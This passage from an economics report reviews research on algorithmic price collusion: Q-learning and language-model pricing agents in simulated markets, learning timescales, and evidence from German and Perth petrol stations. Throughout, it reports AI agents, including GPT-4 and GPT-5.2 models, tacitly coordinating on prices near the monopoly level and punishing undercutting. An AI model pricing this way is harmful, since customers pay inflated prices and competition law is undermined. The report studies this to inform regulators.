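
Luo and colleagues explain the second row by pointing out that lower costs make undercutting more attractive. With unequal costs, the lower-cost firm does best with a program that competes and hardly adapts, so the other firm has no one to collude with. Calvano and colleagues had found much more collusion between unequal firms. The profit gain was 81 percent when one firm's cost was 0.75 and the other's was 1, and 76 percent when the lower cost was 0.5. But they gave both firms identical learning settings, and the collusion may have depended on neither firm being able to choose a program that suited its own position.

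A shorter horizon also reduced collusion. Luo and colleagues compared horizons of 10,000 and 3,000 periods, or about three months and one month if prices changed every 15 minutes. With 3,000 periods, firms favoured robust programs because exploitable ones had less time to adapt and recover their losses.

Starting values affect whether a program keeps competing or tries another price, because the learning rule uses them to update its estimates. Suppose a trained program's best entries are all 6.75, the value of sharing the monopoly profit forever, and it meets an unfamiliar rival that prices competitively. It earns 0.223, so its new estimate is 0.223 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.64. At a learning rate of 0.5, the entry falls to 6.69, below the others, and the program moves on to another price. If the entries were instead 4.46, the value of competing forever, the new estimate would be 0.223 + 0.95 × 4.46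 = 4.46. The entry would not change, and the program would go on competing.

When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs, the programs kept the high values they had learned with their old partners, which probably helped them recover so quickly. But high starting values can produce high prices even among programs that can't punish, and Calvano and colleagues report the new pairs' profits but no deviation test. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among their trained pairs.

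The equilibria also depend on which programs the firms can choose from. Luo and colleagues ran a second version with upper confidence bound (UCB) learners, which favour prices with high average profits but add a bonus for prices they have rarely tried. These learners colluded more than the Q-learners. But when Luo and colleagues added a randomly initialised Q-learner to the options, it exploited most of the UCB programs and became part of the equilibrium, although the same kind of program had been one of the weaker choices among the Q-learners.

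### Language models that start with a history

Luo and colleagues also tested language models, which they "trained" by putting a record of earlier play in the prompt. Some models got no record, and others got a record of play against a copy of themselves, a robust Q-learning program or a seller that copied its rival's last move. Some prompts also advised the model, for example, to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. GPT5-mini chose among four prices. The models stopped changing their strategies after about 30 periods, and Luo and colleagues compared the results at period 50.

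Without a history or advice, the model charged the competitive price unless the game happened to start at a collusive one. Two versions with histories formed equilibria and earned close to the full collusive profit, both against themselves and against each other. One had played the robust Q-learner. The other had played the copying seller and been advised to predict its rival. In some pairings, this second version brought prices back up after a long competitive stretch. Luo and colleagues chose six of 24 versions to compare, so other histories or advice could lead to different equilibria.

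### What a short test measures after training

A short test of an untrained Q-learner shows almost nothing about what it will learn. A trained one already has a pricing strategy in the first period, and the result depends mainly on its opponent. Against the agent it trained with, it keeps charging high prices, and Luo and colleagues found profit gains above 80 percent with little or no further learning. Against an agent it did not train with, the profit gain starts near 20 percent and may then rise over thousands or tens of thousands of periods, depending on the learning rate and the starting values.

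A competition authority that tested each firm's program against an unfamiliar standard opponent could record low prices from two programs that charge high prices in the market because they have spent months adapting to each other. If a developer instead tests two programs that trained together, high prices in that test don't show what either program will do when it first meets a competitor's software.

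The competitor may also use a different kind of software. Deng and colleagues found that DQN and PPO quickly outperformed pretrained Q-learners. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language models reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average, but a language model paired with a pretrained Q-learner never did in runs of 1,000 periods. The language model tried to raise prices and the Q-learner didn't respond. Q-learners needed tens of thousands of periods to adjust to a new Q-learner partner, so these runs were too short to rule out later collusion.

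## Do real markets hold still long enough for learning?

In most of the simulations described so far, the demand formula, the unit cost and the number of sellers stay the same for a million periods, and only the sellers' behaviour changes. In a real market, when a supplier raises its prices or a new competitor opens, much of what a program has learned may no longer be true. Whether the program can finish learning before the market changes depends partly on how long a period lasts.

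### From periods to calendar time

The table converts three numbers from earlier sections into calendar time: the 300 periods in each of Fish and colleagues' runs, the 50,000 periods in which Frick's neural-network programs could learn to collude, and the 850,000 periods in an average Q-learning session at the midpoint settings.

| Length of a period | 300 periods | 50,000 periods | 850,000 periods |
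| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One second | 5 minutes | 14 hours | 10 days |
| One minute | 5 hours | 35 days | 1.6 years |
| One hour | 12.5 days | 5.7 years | 97 years |
| One day | 10 months | 137 years | 2,300 years |

Real sellers are spread across the lower rows of the table. Some large online retailers can reprice only once a week, while others can reprice within the hour. Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue, since even periods of a few minutes would make their sessions last several years or more.

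A firm can't avoid this just by repricing faster, because a program learns about demand from sales. Suppose a shop serves 100 customers an hour, arriving at random. Hourly sales typically vary by about 10 percent from chance alone. Sales per minute, when the shop serves only one or two customers, vary by nearly 80 percent. Repricing every minute gives the program 60 times as many observations but no more total information about customers. In the original market, the best price against a random rival earns only about 12 percent more than charging 1.78, so a program learning from such noisy profits would need to visit each entry in its table many more times.

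Rivals' prices don't have this problem, because a program can read them exactly. Short periods therefore help a program learn how a rival reacts to a price cut, even if they don't help it learn how customers react.

### When lessons go out of date

The time a program takes to learn to collude is the number of periods it needs multiplied by the length of a period. It must finish well before the market changes enough to make what it learned wrong, because the firm collects collusive profits only between those two points. If a market changes once a year, a program that reprices every hour gets 8,760 periods between changes. One that reprices every minute gets 525,600, still fewer than the 850,000 in an average session.

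Whether a market change matters depends on what the program has learned. A petrol station's wholesale cost changes daily, so a table of pump prices soon goes out of date, while a table of margins over wholesale cost would last longer.

Whether a program has time to learn also depends on the kind of change. A rival that is still learning makes the market unstable, but the instability fades once the rival stops experimenting, however long a period lasts. Recurring shocks, such as busy and quiet days, continue indefinitely but follow the same pattern, so a program that runs for long enough can learn to price for them. A permanent shift, such as a new tax or the closure of a competitor, happens once, and the program has no earlier experience of it.

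### Random demand and random costs

Calvano and colleagues tested the effect of recurring shocks by varying the appeal of buying nothing, which is fixed at 0 in their main experiment. In each period this value was −0.15, 0 or 0.15 with equal probability, and the programs chose prices without knowing the value. The average profit gain fell from 85 to 80 percent. With shocks of 0.25, it fell to 70 percent.

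Under their demand formula, each seller normally sells to 36 percent of customers when both charge the monopoly price. The larger shocks move that share between 25 and 44 percent. At the competitive price, each seller's share moves only between 43 and 49 percent. So profits are noisiest at the high prices the programs would have to learn to keep.

The test is easier than a real market in one respect, because the shocks come from the same distribution in every period. Any pair of prices therefore earns the same average profit at the end of a session as at the start. The shocks add noise that the programs have to average over, but what the programs learn about profits does not go out of date.

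Programs that can see the state of demand before they set prices could collude either more or less than programs that can't, according to *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*. They can learn a suitable price for each state, which makes it easier to coordinate. But in a boom, a seller gains more by undercutting, and the punishment may come when demand is lower and there is less profit to lose. With three demand states, each program's table would also grow from 3,375 entries to 10,125.

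*How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) compares four learning algorithms in markets where part of each shock carries over into the next period. Performance dropped significantly in logit markets but stayed stable in Hotelling markets, where customers are spread along a line between two shops and weigh price against distance. In markets with linear demand, the shocks raised profits. The ranking of the algorithms was much the same in all three. DDPG, a neural-network method that outputs a price directly, showed the strongest tendency to collude when demand was stable.

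The higher profits in linear markets don't necessarily mean more collusion. With linear demand, a single seller's maximum profit is proportional to the square of the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the unit cost. If that gap is 20 percent above its average half the time and 20 percent below it the other half, and the seller adjusts its price each time, its average profit is (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.04 times what it would earn in a steady market. If profit gain is measured against the steady market, the extra 4 percent is counted as collusion.

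Random costs can make undercutting more tempting. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero (2022) added random costs to Klein's market, in which two Q-learning programs take turns setting a price and the cheaper seller serves everyone. The unit cost jumped at random between a high and a low value, and each program chose its price based on the current cost and the rival's price. He ran 300 simulations of 500,000 periods each and examined the last 1,000 periods.

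The programs earned more than the competitive profit even when costs varied. With modest uncertainty, they settled on a constant price or on the Edgeworth cycles that Klein found. With more uncertainty, only price wars remained. Ballestero's explanation is that programs tend to hold a common price while costs are high, but a fall in cost gives each of them a reason to try to take the whole market.

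I doubt that a longer run would have prevented the price wars. With 13 possible prices and two cost levels, each program's table has only 338 entries. On Ballestero's exploration schedule, a program makes about 18,000 random picks, or more than 50 per entry. That is a lot of exploration by the standards of this literature, so the programs probably undercut because it was profitable.

Random demand can also hide what a rival has done, which should make punishment harder. Ballestero cites a 2021 study by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning programs that chose quantities still learned to collude, even though they could not observe their rival's choice perfectly.

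### Competitors that come and go

Calvano and colleagues found that random entry and exit hindered collusion more than any of their other variations. One seller kept joining and leaving the market. It had a 0.1 percent chance of switching each period in one version and a 0.01 percent chance in another, so it stayed in or out for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The profit gain fell below 60 percent. The programs played best replies to each other in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, compared with about half in the main experiment. Punishments were mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases.

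They blame a combination of uncertainty and a larger table. Table size can't explain much when there are only two sellers, because the program adds only 15 situations, one for each price it might have charged while alone, and the table grows from 3,375 entries to 3,600. A more important reason may be that the two sellers face each other only half the time, so each program gets about half as much practice at competing and punishing.

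The outsider's visits are also recurring shocks, although they last much longer than the demand shocks. In a session of 1.5 million periods, it would enter or leave about 1,500 times at the higher switching rate and 150 times at the lower one, so the programs can learn what to do when it returns. A stay of 1,000 periods is about 17 hours if a period lasts a minute, and six weeks if it lasts an hour. Calvano and colleagues consider even 10,000 periods short for markets with fast algorithms, where a real competitor would probably stay much longer. Longer stays would give the programs more time to adapt to each visit, but fewer visits to learn from.

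### A change that happens only once

The Q-learning update rule gives some idea of how settled programs would react to a permanent shift. Suppose two programs with a learning rate α = 0.15 and a discount factor δ = 0.95 have stopped exploring and both charge 1.78. Each earns 0.322 per period, so its Q-table entry for 1.78 is about 6.45. Suppose also that the next-best entry in that row is 6.20.

Suppose the unit cost rises permanently from 1 to 1.2. Each program sells to about 41.5 percent of customers, so its profit falls by 0.2 × 0.415 = 0.083, to 0.239. The entry for 1.78 starts to fall towards 0.239/(1 − 0.95), or 4.78. After about 22 periods it drops below 6.20, and the programs switch to another price. That price looks better only because its entry still reflects the old cost. Once the programs use it, its entry will fall too, and they will keep switching prices until the entries they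 rely on match the new market.

If the cost had fallen to 0.8 instead, profit at 1.78 would have risen to 0.405 and the entry would have risen towards 8.1. No other entry in the row would change, so the programs would keep charging 1.78 indefinitely, even though the competitive price would have fallen from 1.47 to about 1.29. The programs search again only when a change lowers their profit. A firm that expected permanent shifts would therefore have to keep some exploration going, which costs money and, as Conjeaud's simulations suggest, can stop strategies from settling.

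This arithmetic follows only one row of the table, and a full simulation could turn out differently. In their closest experiment, Calvano and colleagues gave settled programs a new partner, and the programs adapted in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A tenth of 1.5 million periods is 150,000, which is 104 days at one period a minute and 17 years at one an hour. Recovery after a change in costs or demand might take longer, because the new partner had learned in the same market, whereas a cost change alters the profit behind every entry in the table.

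A brief disturbance to prices does much less damage than a change in the market. In 92 percent of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues studied closely, the final strategies led back to the usual prices from all 225 possible price pairs. In their example session, prices took six periods on average to return, and 18 at most.

### German petrol stations

Petrol is one of the few markets where researchers can look for these effects outside a simulation. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a government database within a minute. Researchers can use the database to track every station's price minute by minute, and pricing software can use it to track rivals' prices in the same way.

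According to the trade press, self-learning pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, estimated its effect on competition. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station priced. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same title, describe the method, which uses four markers: how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it responds to rivals, and how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices and to the local weather. A station counts as an adopter if at least two markers show their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

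Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a better manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters. Headquarters can subsidise or support the software, and its decision shouldn't depend on how well any single station is run.

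On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The increase was limited to stations with local competitors. Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should help a station without competitors just as much. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 percent. After adopting in such a market, a station was more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

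*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), an earlier draft of the study, found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs were learning tacitly collusive strategies, since the simulations by Calvano and colleagues also show slow learning. The draft's data run from January 2016 to December 2018, and most adoption happened in mid-2017, so the data include roughly half a year of higher margins. A study whose data ended in mid-2018 would have found little or no effect, and the draft can't show whether the increase lasted.

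A year is too short for the stations to have been running untrained Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which would be the simplest explanation. To fit the 850,000 periods those programs needed into a year, a station would have to reprice every 37 seconds, day and night. Frick's 50,000 periods would require a new price only every ten and a half minutes. The stations may therefore have used a faster method, or their software may have arrived partly trained. Clark and Ershov report that such software begins by training on historical prices, sales and costs. Or the delay may have little to do with learning, since owners could have taken months to trust the software with higher prices.

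### Why price data can't identify the algorithm

Very different pricing methods can produce the same record of prices and times. A learning program may match a rival's price cut immediately because it has learned that matching discourages cuts, but a one-line rule written by a programmer would do the same. In 2015, Shell introduced a guarantee in Germany to match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations for its loyalty-card holders, which would also have this effect. Assad and colleagues repeated their analysis without Shell stations and found much the same results, but they couldn't rule out private rules of this sort at other brands.

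The software companies reveal little about their methods or customers, and even basic facts are in dispute. Harrington (2024) writes that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany, and a German trade magazine reported in 2017 that it was available there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

It also isn't clear that a2i's method could learn to collude. According to the company's published description, the program predicts outcomes from prices, sales, traffic and the weather, then chooses a price to meet the station's goals. The description doesn't mention experimenting with prices. Assad and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that sellers can't reach a collusive equilibrium if they only adapt to their rivals' past behaviour and maximise current profit. They add that programs that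 plan a sequence of prices could still cooperate more easily, because they detect and respond to price cuts so quickly.

Researchers also can't see whether competing stations bought the same pricing software. If they did, the supplier could be coordinating prices by pooling its customers' information, and no program would have needed to learn to collude by itself. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software.

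Estimated adoption also depends on the markers. The 2021 draft used three, including the average size of price changes, and classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters, with a margin increase of 9 percent. The later version used four markers and has fewer adopters and a larger margin increase. In both versions, margins rise only when all the competitors adopt.

### How long people took in Perth

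Human managers can also be slow to coordinate prices. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studies 15 years of petrol prices in Perth, Western Australia. Under the Fuelwatch scheme, every station submits its price for the next day by 2 pm and must keep it for 24 hours. All prices are public and sellers choose them simultaneously, so the market closely resembles the simulated ones.

Perth's petrol prices moved in cycles, with a sharp jump followed by daily cuts. Before April 2009 the jumps could fall on any day of the week. Then BP, the largest retailer with about 22 percent of stations, began to lead the market towards jumps on Thursdays. It used experimental price changes to signal its intentions and test whether rivals would follow. From March 2010 the daily cuts also converged on two cents a litre, and margins began to grow. BP and Caltex fought a price war during the transition,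 and the new pattern was not stable until August 2012.

Perth's average margin rose from 4.85 to 10.01 cents a litre after March 2010, but margins were rising across Australia. Relative to other cities, Perth's rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19 to 64 percent, depending on the years included.

The transition took about 1,200 daily prices, roughly one seven-hundredth the length of an average Q-learning session. The managers had an advantage over the simulated programs because they knew their rivals were firms with reasons of their own, and so could interpret a single Thursday price jump as an invitation to coordinate.

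They also had a stable market. Byrne and de Roos report no major changes in market structure, demand or policy between 2009 and 2015. In earlier years, the jump in costs after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita and the oil price shock of 2008–2009 had each made the price cycle collapse.

Melbourne petrol stations could change prices during the day, but this didn't help them coordinate sooner. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne explains that retailers there spent nearly five years in a dispute over who would move first and when. Perth's daily limit on price changes left no room for that dispute, and its retailers settled much sooner. Converting periods into calendar time can therefore mislead when having more periods per year also gives sellers more to disagree about.

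### Financial markets

Trading programs can complete periods far faster than shops can. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions could happen in days or even hours. With 6.5 trading hours a day, 850,000 periods would take 36 trading days at one period per second, or 14 minutes at one per millisecond.

Calvano and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over directly to financial markets, where supply and demand work differently and individual traders usually have less power over prices. But the sums are so large that even a small effect on prices could bring large profits and concern antitrust authorities. Conditions in financial markets can also change much faster than in petrol retailing. A program that needs 36 trading days to learn is exposed to 36 days of news, while one that needs 14 minutes might finish between two announcements.

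## How do prices move over time when language models set them?

A seller that reprices every hour gets through 300 periods in less than two weeks, and few markets change much in that time. If language models can reach lasting high prices that fast, they avoid the slow learning that makes Q-learning an unlikely threat in real markets. But most of the evidence is averages from the last part of short runs. Few experiments show how prices reached that level, and the longer experiments give conflicting results on whether prices stay there.

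### What the agent works from

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the agent that Fish and colleagues built relies on the current prompt for all its information about the market. The prompt contains the instruction, the unit cost, the market history, the agent's notes and a price ceiling, described as the price above which no customer would buy. With a unit cost of $1, the ceiling is $4.51, more than twice the monopoly price. The notes are in two files, one for plans and one for insights. The model rewrites both every period, so the agent loses any lesson it doesn't copy into the new version.

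Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 as a single seller 12 times with the files kept and 12 times with both files wiped after every period. It settled at the monopoly price in all 12 runs that kept the files, but in only 6 of the runs that wiped them.

Because the market history covers only the last 100 periods, an agent at the end of a 300-period run has no direct record of how prices reached their current level. The prompt also omits the total number of periods, so the agent has no final period to plan for.

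### Two prompts and where they lead

The main experiment compares two prompts, which I'll call the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both make long-run profit the top priority and instruct the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt allows risky options for gathering data, adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and instructs the agent to commit to a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

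Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods, with GPT-4 setting both sellers' prices. In a third of the runs they multiplied all money amounts by 3.2, and in another third by 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. The prices below are converted back to the original scale.

Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.473 under both prompts. They were much higher under the profit prompt, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.925 and profits came close to the monopoly level. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

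The gap between the two prompts doesn't seem to come from the fact about customers that only the undercutting prompt includes. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The prompts differ in which considerations they emphasise. Wording had a similar effect in auctions. Agents reminded that lower bids bring higher profits earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 percent.

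The March 2026 revision of the paper repeats the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning level and includes a variant of the undercutting prompt that asks for profit sooner rather than later. The table shows averages over periods 251 to 300. Sales are multiplied by 100 in this experiment, so competitive profit is 22.3 and monopoly profit is 33.7.

| Model and prompt | Runs | Average price | Median price | Average profit | Profit gain |
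| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 21 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt asking for profit sooner | 12 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 21 | 1.79 | 1.72 | 27.2 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting prompt, but earned less. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every period of every run, the profit gain would have been 0.89, about twice what GPT-5.2 achieved. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between runs, between the two sellers or from one period to the next, and the averages don't show which. The same calculation for GPT-4 with the undercutting prompt gives a profit gain of 0.68, compared with the 0.55 it achieved, so its prices varied less.

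### High from the first period

Fish and colleagues write that their agents reach high prices "quickly and robustly". Their figures plot only the averages from the last 50 periods, so the evidence on speed is indirect.

GPT-4 learns fast when it is the only seller. In three runs, it found near-optimal prices within 100 periods and then earned 99 percent of the best possible profit in 96 percent of the remaining periods. Two sellers face a harder problem because each one's best price depends on the other's.

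The closest thing to a price path is a sample prompt from period 10 of one run, which lists the run's full history to that point. That run's instructions were worded slightly differently from both main prompts.

| Period | Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 52.9 |
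| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 24.8 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 33.4 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 32.7 |

Both prices were above the competitive level in every period, including the first, when neither agent knew anything about its rival. A Q-learning program also starts with high prices, because it picks them at random. A language model starts with a guess, which the ceiling in the prompt may influence. In another sample run, the rival opened at $2.76, halfway between the $1 cost and the $4.51 ceiling. An agent told that customers might pay up to $4.51 has little reason to open near the competitive price of $1.47.

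In this run, prices jumped around for six periods, came within five cents of each other in period 7, and were edging down by period 9. They didn't drift slowly upwards, as they might if agents had to learn to collude. By period 9 they were also close to the monopoly price, so the agents got there quickly in the sense that Fish and colleagues mean.

But the calm might not have lasted, because the agent had recommended in its notes pricing 25 to 50 cents below the rival. With the rival at 1.80, that meant a price between 1.30 and 1.55, a range that includes the competitive price. A run that stopped after period 9 would have recorded near-monopoly profits just as the agent was planning a deep cut.

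### How much prices still move later on

Fish and colleagues published several hundred sentences from the agents' plans, each labelled with its period. In period 23, one agent with the profit prompt was keeping its price between 2.1 and 2.2 (converted to the original scale). By period 56, another had narrowed its range to between 2.25 and 2.26. Both ranges are well above the monopoly price, which is the price a profit-maximizing cartel would choose.

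Agents with the undercutting prompt wrote more varied plans. In period 187, one was still considering a gradual rise to between 2.2 and 2.5, while in period 271 another was aiming for 1.42 to 1.49, almost exactly the competitive level. Fish and colleagues took these examples from different runs to illustrate types of plan, so they can't show how common each pattern was. The plans also don't show what agents actually charged, although Fish and colleagues found that inserting a plan to undercut made agents charge less in the next period.

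A regression on periods 101 to 300 compares each price with the agent's previous price, after subtracting the agent's average for the run. When an agent charged 0.10 more than its average, its next price was typically about 0.05 above average under the profit prompt and about 0.03 above under the undercutting prompt. If prices had mostly been sliding slowly in one direction, a price far from the average would have been followed by one almost as far away.

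Much of the movement therefore consisted of brief jumps around a stable level. Prices could still have been sliding slowly, which a 50-period average would miss. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one run length.

### Ten times as many periods

Keystone, a consultancy, extended the same experiment to 3,000 periods. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues used the profit prompt and the same market with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini (a smaller model trained to reason before it answers). They ran each model eight times with two sellers.

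Bagaria and colleagues found no evidence of sustained tacit collusion. Their agents tried a range of prices, then moved down towards the competitive price and mostly stayed there. The o3-mini agents reached it within 500 to 700 periods, which is 16 to 23 months at one price a day. GPT-4o took longer, and in some runs hadn't reached it after 3,000 periods. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that in industries that change prices rarely, high prices might last for a while before competition removes them.

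Bagaria and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Fish and colleagues because of newer models or longer runs. They think the models are the more likely reason, arguing that a more capable model reacts faster to its rival and so drives prices down sooner. The single-seller results fit this, since o3-mini found the monopoly price within 50 periods and GPT-4o needed 300 to 500.

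The length of the run seems to matter at least as much. If o3-mini needed 500 periods or more to reach the competitive price, a 300-period test of the same agents would probably have shown high prices, as Fish and colleagues found with GPT-4. The GPT-5.2 results also count against the idea that more capable models compete sooner. GPT-5.2 is much newer than o3-mini, yet its average price after 300 periods was still about 70 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The two findings could be consistent if GPT-5.2's prices would also have fallen later, but Fish and colleagues stopped too soon to find out.

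The Keystone results are a weak basis for a general conclusion. They come from a blog post that shows prices mainly as graphs, with no averages or statistical tests for the two-seller runs. At least one of its figures, a 33 percent success rate for GPT-4o as a single seller, isn't possible with the eight runs the post describes. A long run can also reveal high prices that form late, since the pairs of language models in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* took 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion.

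### When the record is a summary

How long high prices last also depends on what information the agent gets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to set prices. The first agent copies Fish and colleagues' design, in which it sets a new price every period and receives a full list of recent prices. The second receives only a summary of how each price has performed, without the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods it gives a probability for each of 21 possible prices, and a computer draws prices from those probabilities until the next update. This is far cheaper, because the seller pays for one request to the model instead of 25 or 50.

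They tested both in a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. The cost is 0.10, customers pay up to 0.36, and the competitive prices for two sellers are between 0.10 and 0.126.

Fish-style agents kept prices high in five runs of 300 periods. Customers kept only 15 percent of the total gains from trade, equivalent to an average price of about 0.32. The summary agents' prices started high but fell rapidly and stayed near the bottom for the rest of the 2,000 periods. Customers kept 95 percent of the gains, equivalent to a price of about 0.11.

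The experiment gives only limited support to Keystone's finding that long runs end in competition, because it changes the agent as well as the run length. An agent that updates every 25 periods makes 80 decisions in 2,000 periods, and one that updates every 50 makes 40. Fish-style agents make 300 decisions in a run less than a sixth as long. The experiment therefore doesn't show what Fish-style agents would do over 2,000 periods.

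Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the logit market at a time to find out which difference mattered, and ran each version five times. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

- Restricting the agent to 21 prices, or asking it for probabilities instead of one price, left prices at about the monopoly level.
- Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full list with a summary, roughly halved the score.
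- Doing both lowered it further, and the complete 50-period design scored 0.13.
- A shorter list of past periods did not lower prices.

Shortening the list did not bring prices down, which suggests that the loss of early high prices from the agent's 100-period list is not enough to explain why prices fall after a few hundred periods in Keystone's long runs. Results varied widely between runs of the versions that gave agents less information, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

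### Sudden changes in both directions

Bichler and colleagues also published price paths for markets that mix different kinds of sellers or have more than two sellers. Each path comes from a single run of at most 300 periods in the identical-products market, so it shows one possible outcome, which may not be typical.

| Sellers | How prices moved | Price at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Fish-style agent and a rule that raises its price after a sale and cuts it after none | Rose one step per period and reached the ceiling in period 21 | 0.36 |
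| A Fish-style agent and a summary agent that updates every period and sees its rival's price | Low and unstable for about 45 periods, then jumped to the ceiling | 0.36 |
| The same pair, with the rival's price hidden from the summary agent | Rose and fell in cycles | 0.26 |
| Three Fish-style agents | Fell towards the competitive level again and again, then reset | 0.26 |
| Four Fish-style agents | Early attempts at high prices failed, then all four held the ceiling from period 74 | 0.36 |
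| A Fish-style agent and coin betting, a standard learning algorithm that can calculate what every price would have earned | High for about 200 periods, then both fell | 0.19 |

Most of these price changes are abrupt. Only the simple rule produced a steady climb, because it can move by only one step at a time. The Fish-style agent matched the rule's price from period 3 onwards, so the pair reached the ceiling as fast as the rule allowed.

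In the run against coin betting, the language model kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it. The coin-betting algorithm stayed one or two steps below the language model's price and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. A trial stopped at period 150 would have shown a high price with no sign that it was about to end.

High prices also appeared with a newer model. Bichler and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning off and with medium reasoning. Without reasoning, a Fish-style agent and an otherwise identical one that read a summary charged 0.36 in almost every period. Two Fish-style agents with medium reasoning repeatedly undercut and then restored a high price, averaging 0.29 over the last 100 periods. These runs don't support the idea that more reasoning quickly leads to competitive prices, but they too lasted only 300 periods.

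Bichler and colleagues call these price regimes, meaning patterns that persist or keep coming back. They don't call them equilibria because they didn't test whether an agent could have earned more by behaving differently.

### When the agent knows how many rounds remain

In theory, sellers can't sustain cooperation if they both know which period is the last. No later period remains in which to punish a price cut in the last one, so both sellers will compete then, whatever happened earlier. A threat to compete in the last period therefore can't deter a price cut in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

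*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested how far language models follow this logic. Its agents, based on Google's Gemini Pro, chose quantities or bids, not prices. In the quantity game, each of two sellers chooses an amount x and earns x × (15 − total amount). The competitive outcome is 5 each, which earns each seller 25. If both cut their amounts to 3.75, each earns 28.1, but if one of them then raises its amount to 5.625, that seller earns 31.6.

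In a ten-round game, the agents behaved as follows:

1. Both started at the competitive amount of 5.
2. In round 2, one agent cut its amount to 4 while the other stayed at 5.
3. By round 5, both had settled at 3.75, the amount that maximises their joint profit.
4. In round 9, one agent raised its amount to 4.5.
5. In round 10, it produced 5.25, its best response to a rival producing 4.5.

Cooperation took four rounds to build and broke down only in the last two, much later than strict theory predicts. Yao and colleagues propose a formula in which the weight an agent gives to its rival's profit shrinks in proportion to the rounds remaining, but it doesn't fit their data well. When the rival has not deviated, the formula gives a weight of about 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, while the weights inferred from the agents' choices are 1.0 and 0.6.

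The prompt may also have encouraged cooperation. In the prompt they published for their cooperative experiments in the bidding game, Yao and colleagues explained why lower bids would benefit everyone and advised the agent to match low bids and punish high ones. Fish and colleagues gave their agents no such advice.

When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents reached the competitive outcome over repeated play. When they didn't tell agents how many rounds there would be, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-term play, and the results depended heavily on the model. Fish and colleagues didn't give the number either, but they explicitly asked for long-run profit, which may be why their agents behaved more consistently.

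Fish and colleagues tested a milder request for impatience, in which the prompt explained that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689, but the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

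Repeated-game theory offers a simpler explanation. Even very impatient sellers can sustain a common price of 1.70 in this market, because the threshold for δ is only about 0.17. An agent could follow the instruction and still have good reason not to undercut. Only an instruction to ignore the future altogether, like the one Yao and colleagues used, removes that reason.

A real pricing agent rarely has a known last period, so the stated horizon matters mainly for test design. If a tester writes "300 rounds" into the prompt and then averages the last 50, the average may include a final breakdown that would never happen in an open-ended market. In the quantity game, that breakdown affected the last fifth of the rounds, but nobody knows whether it would affect the same share of a longer game or just the last two rounds.

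## What speeds up, slows or breaks high prices among language models?

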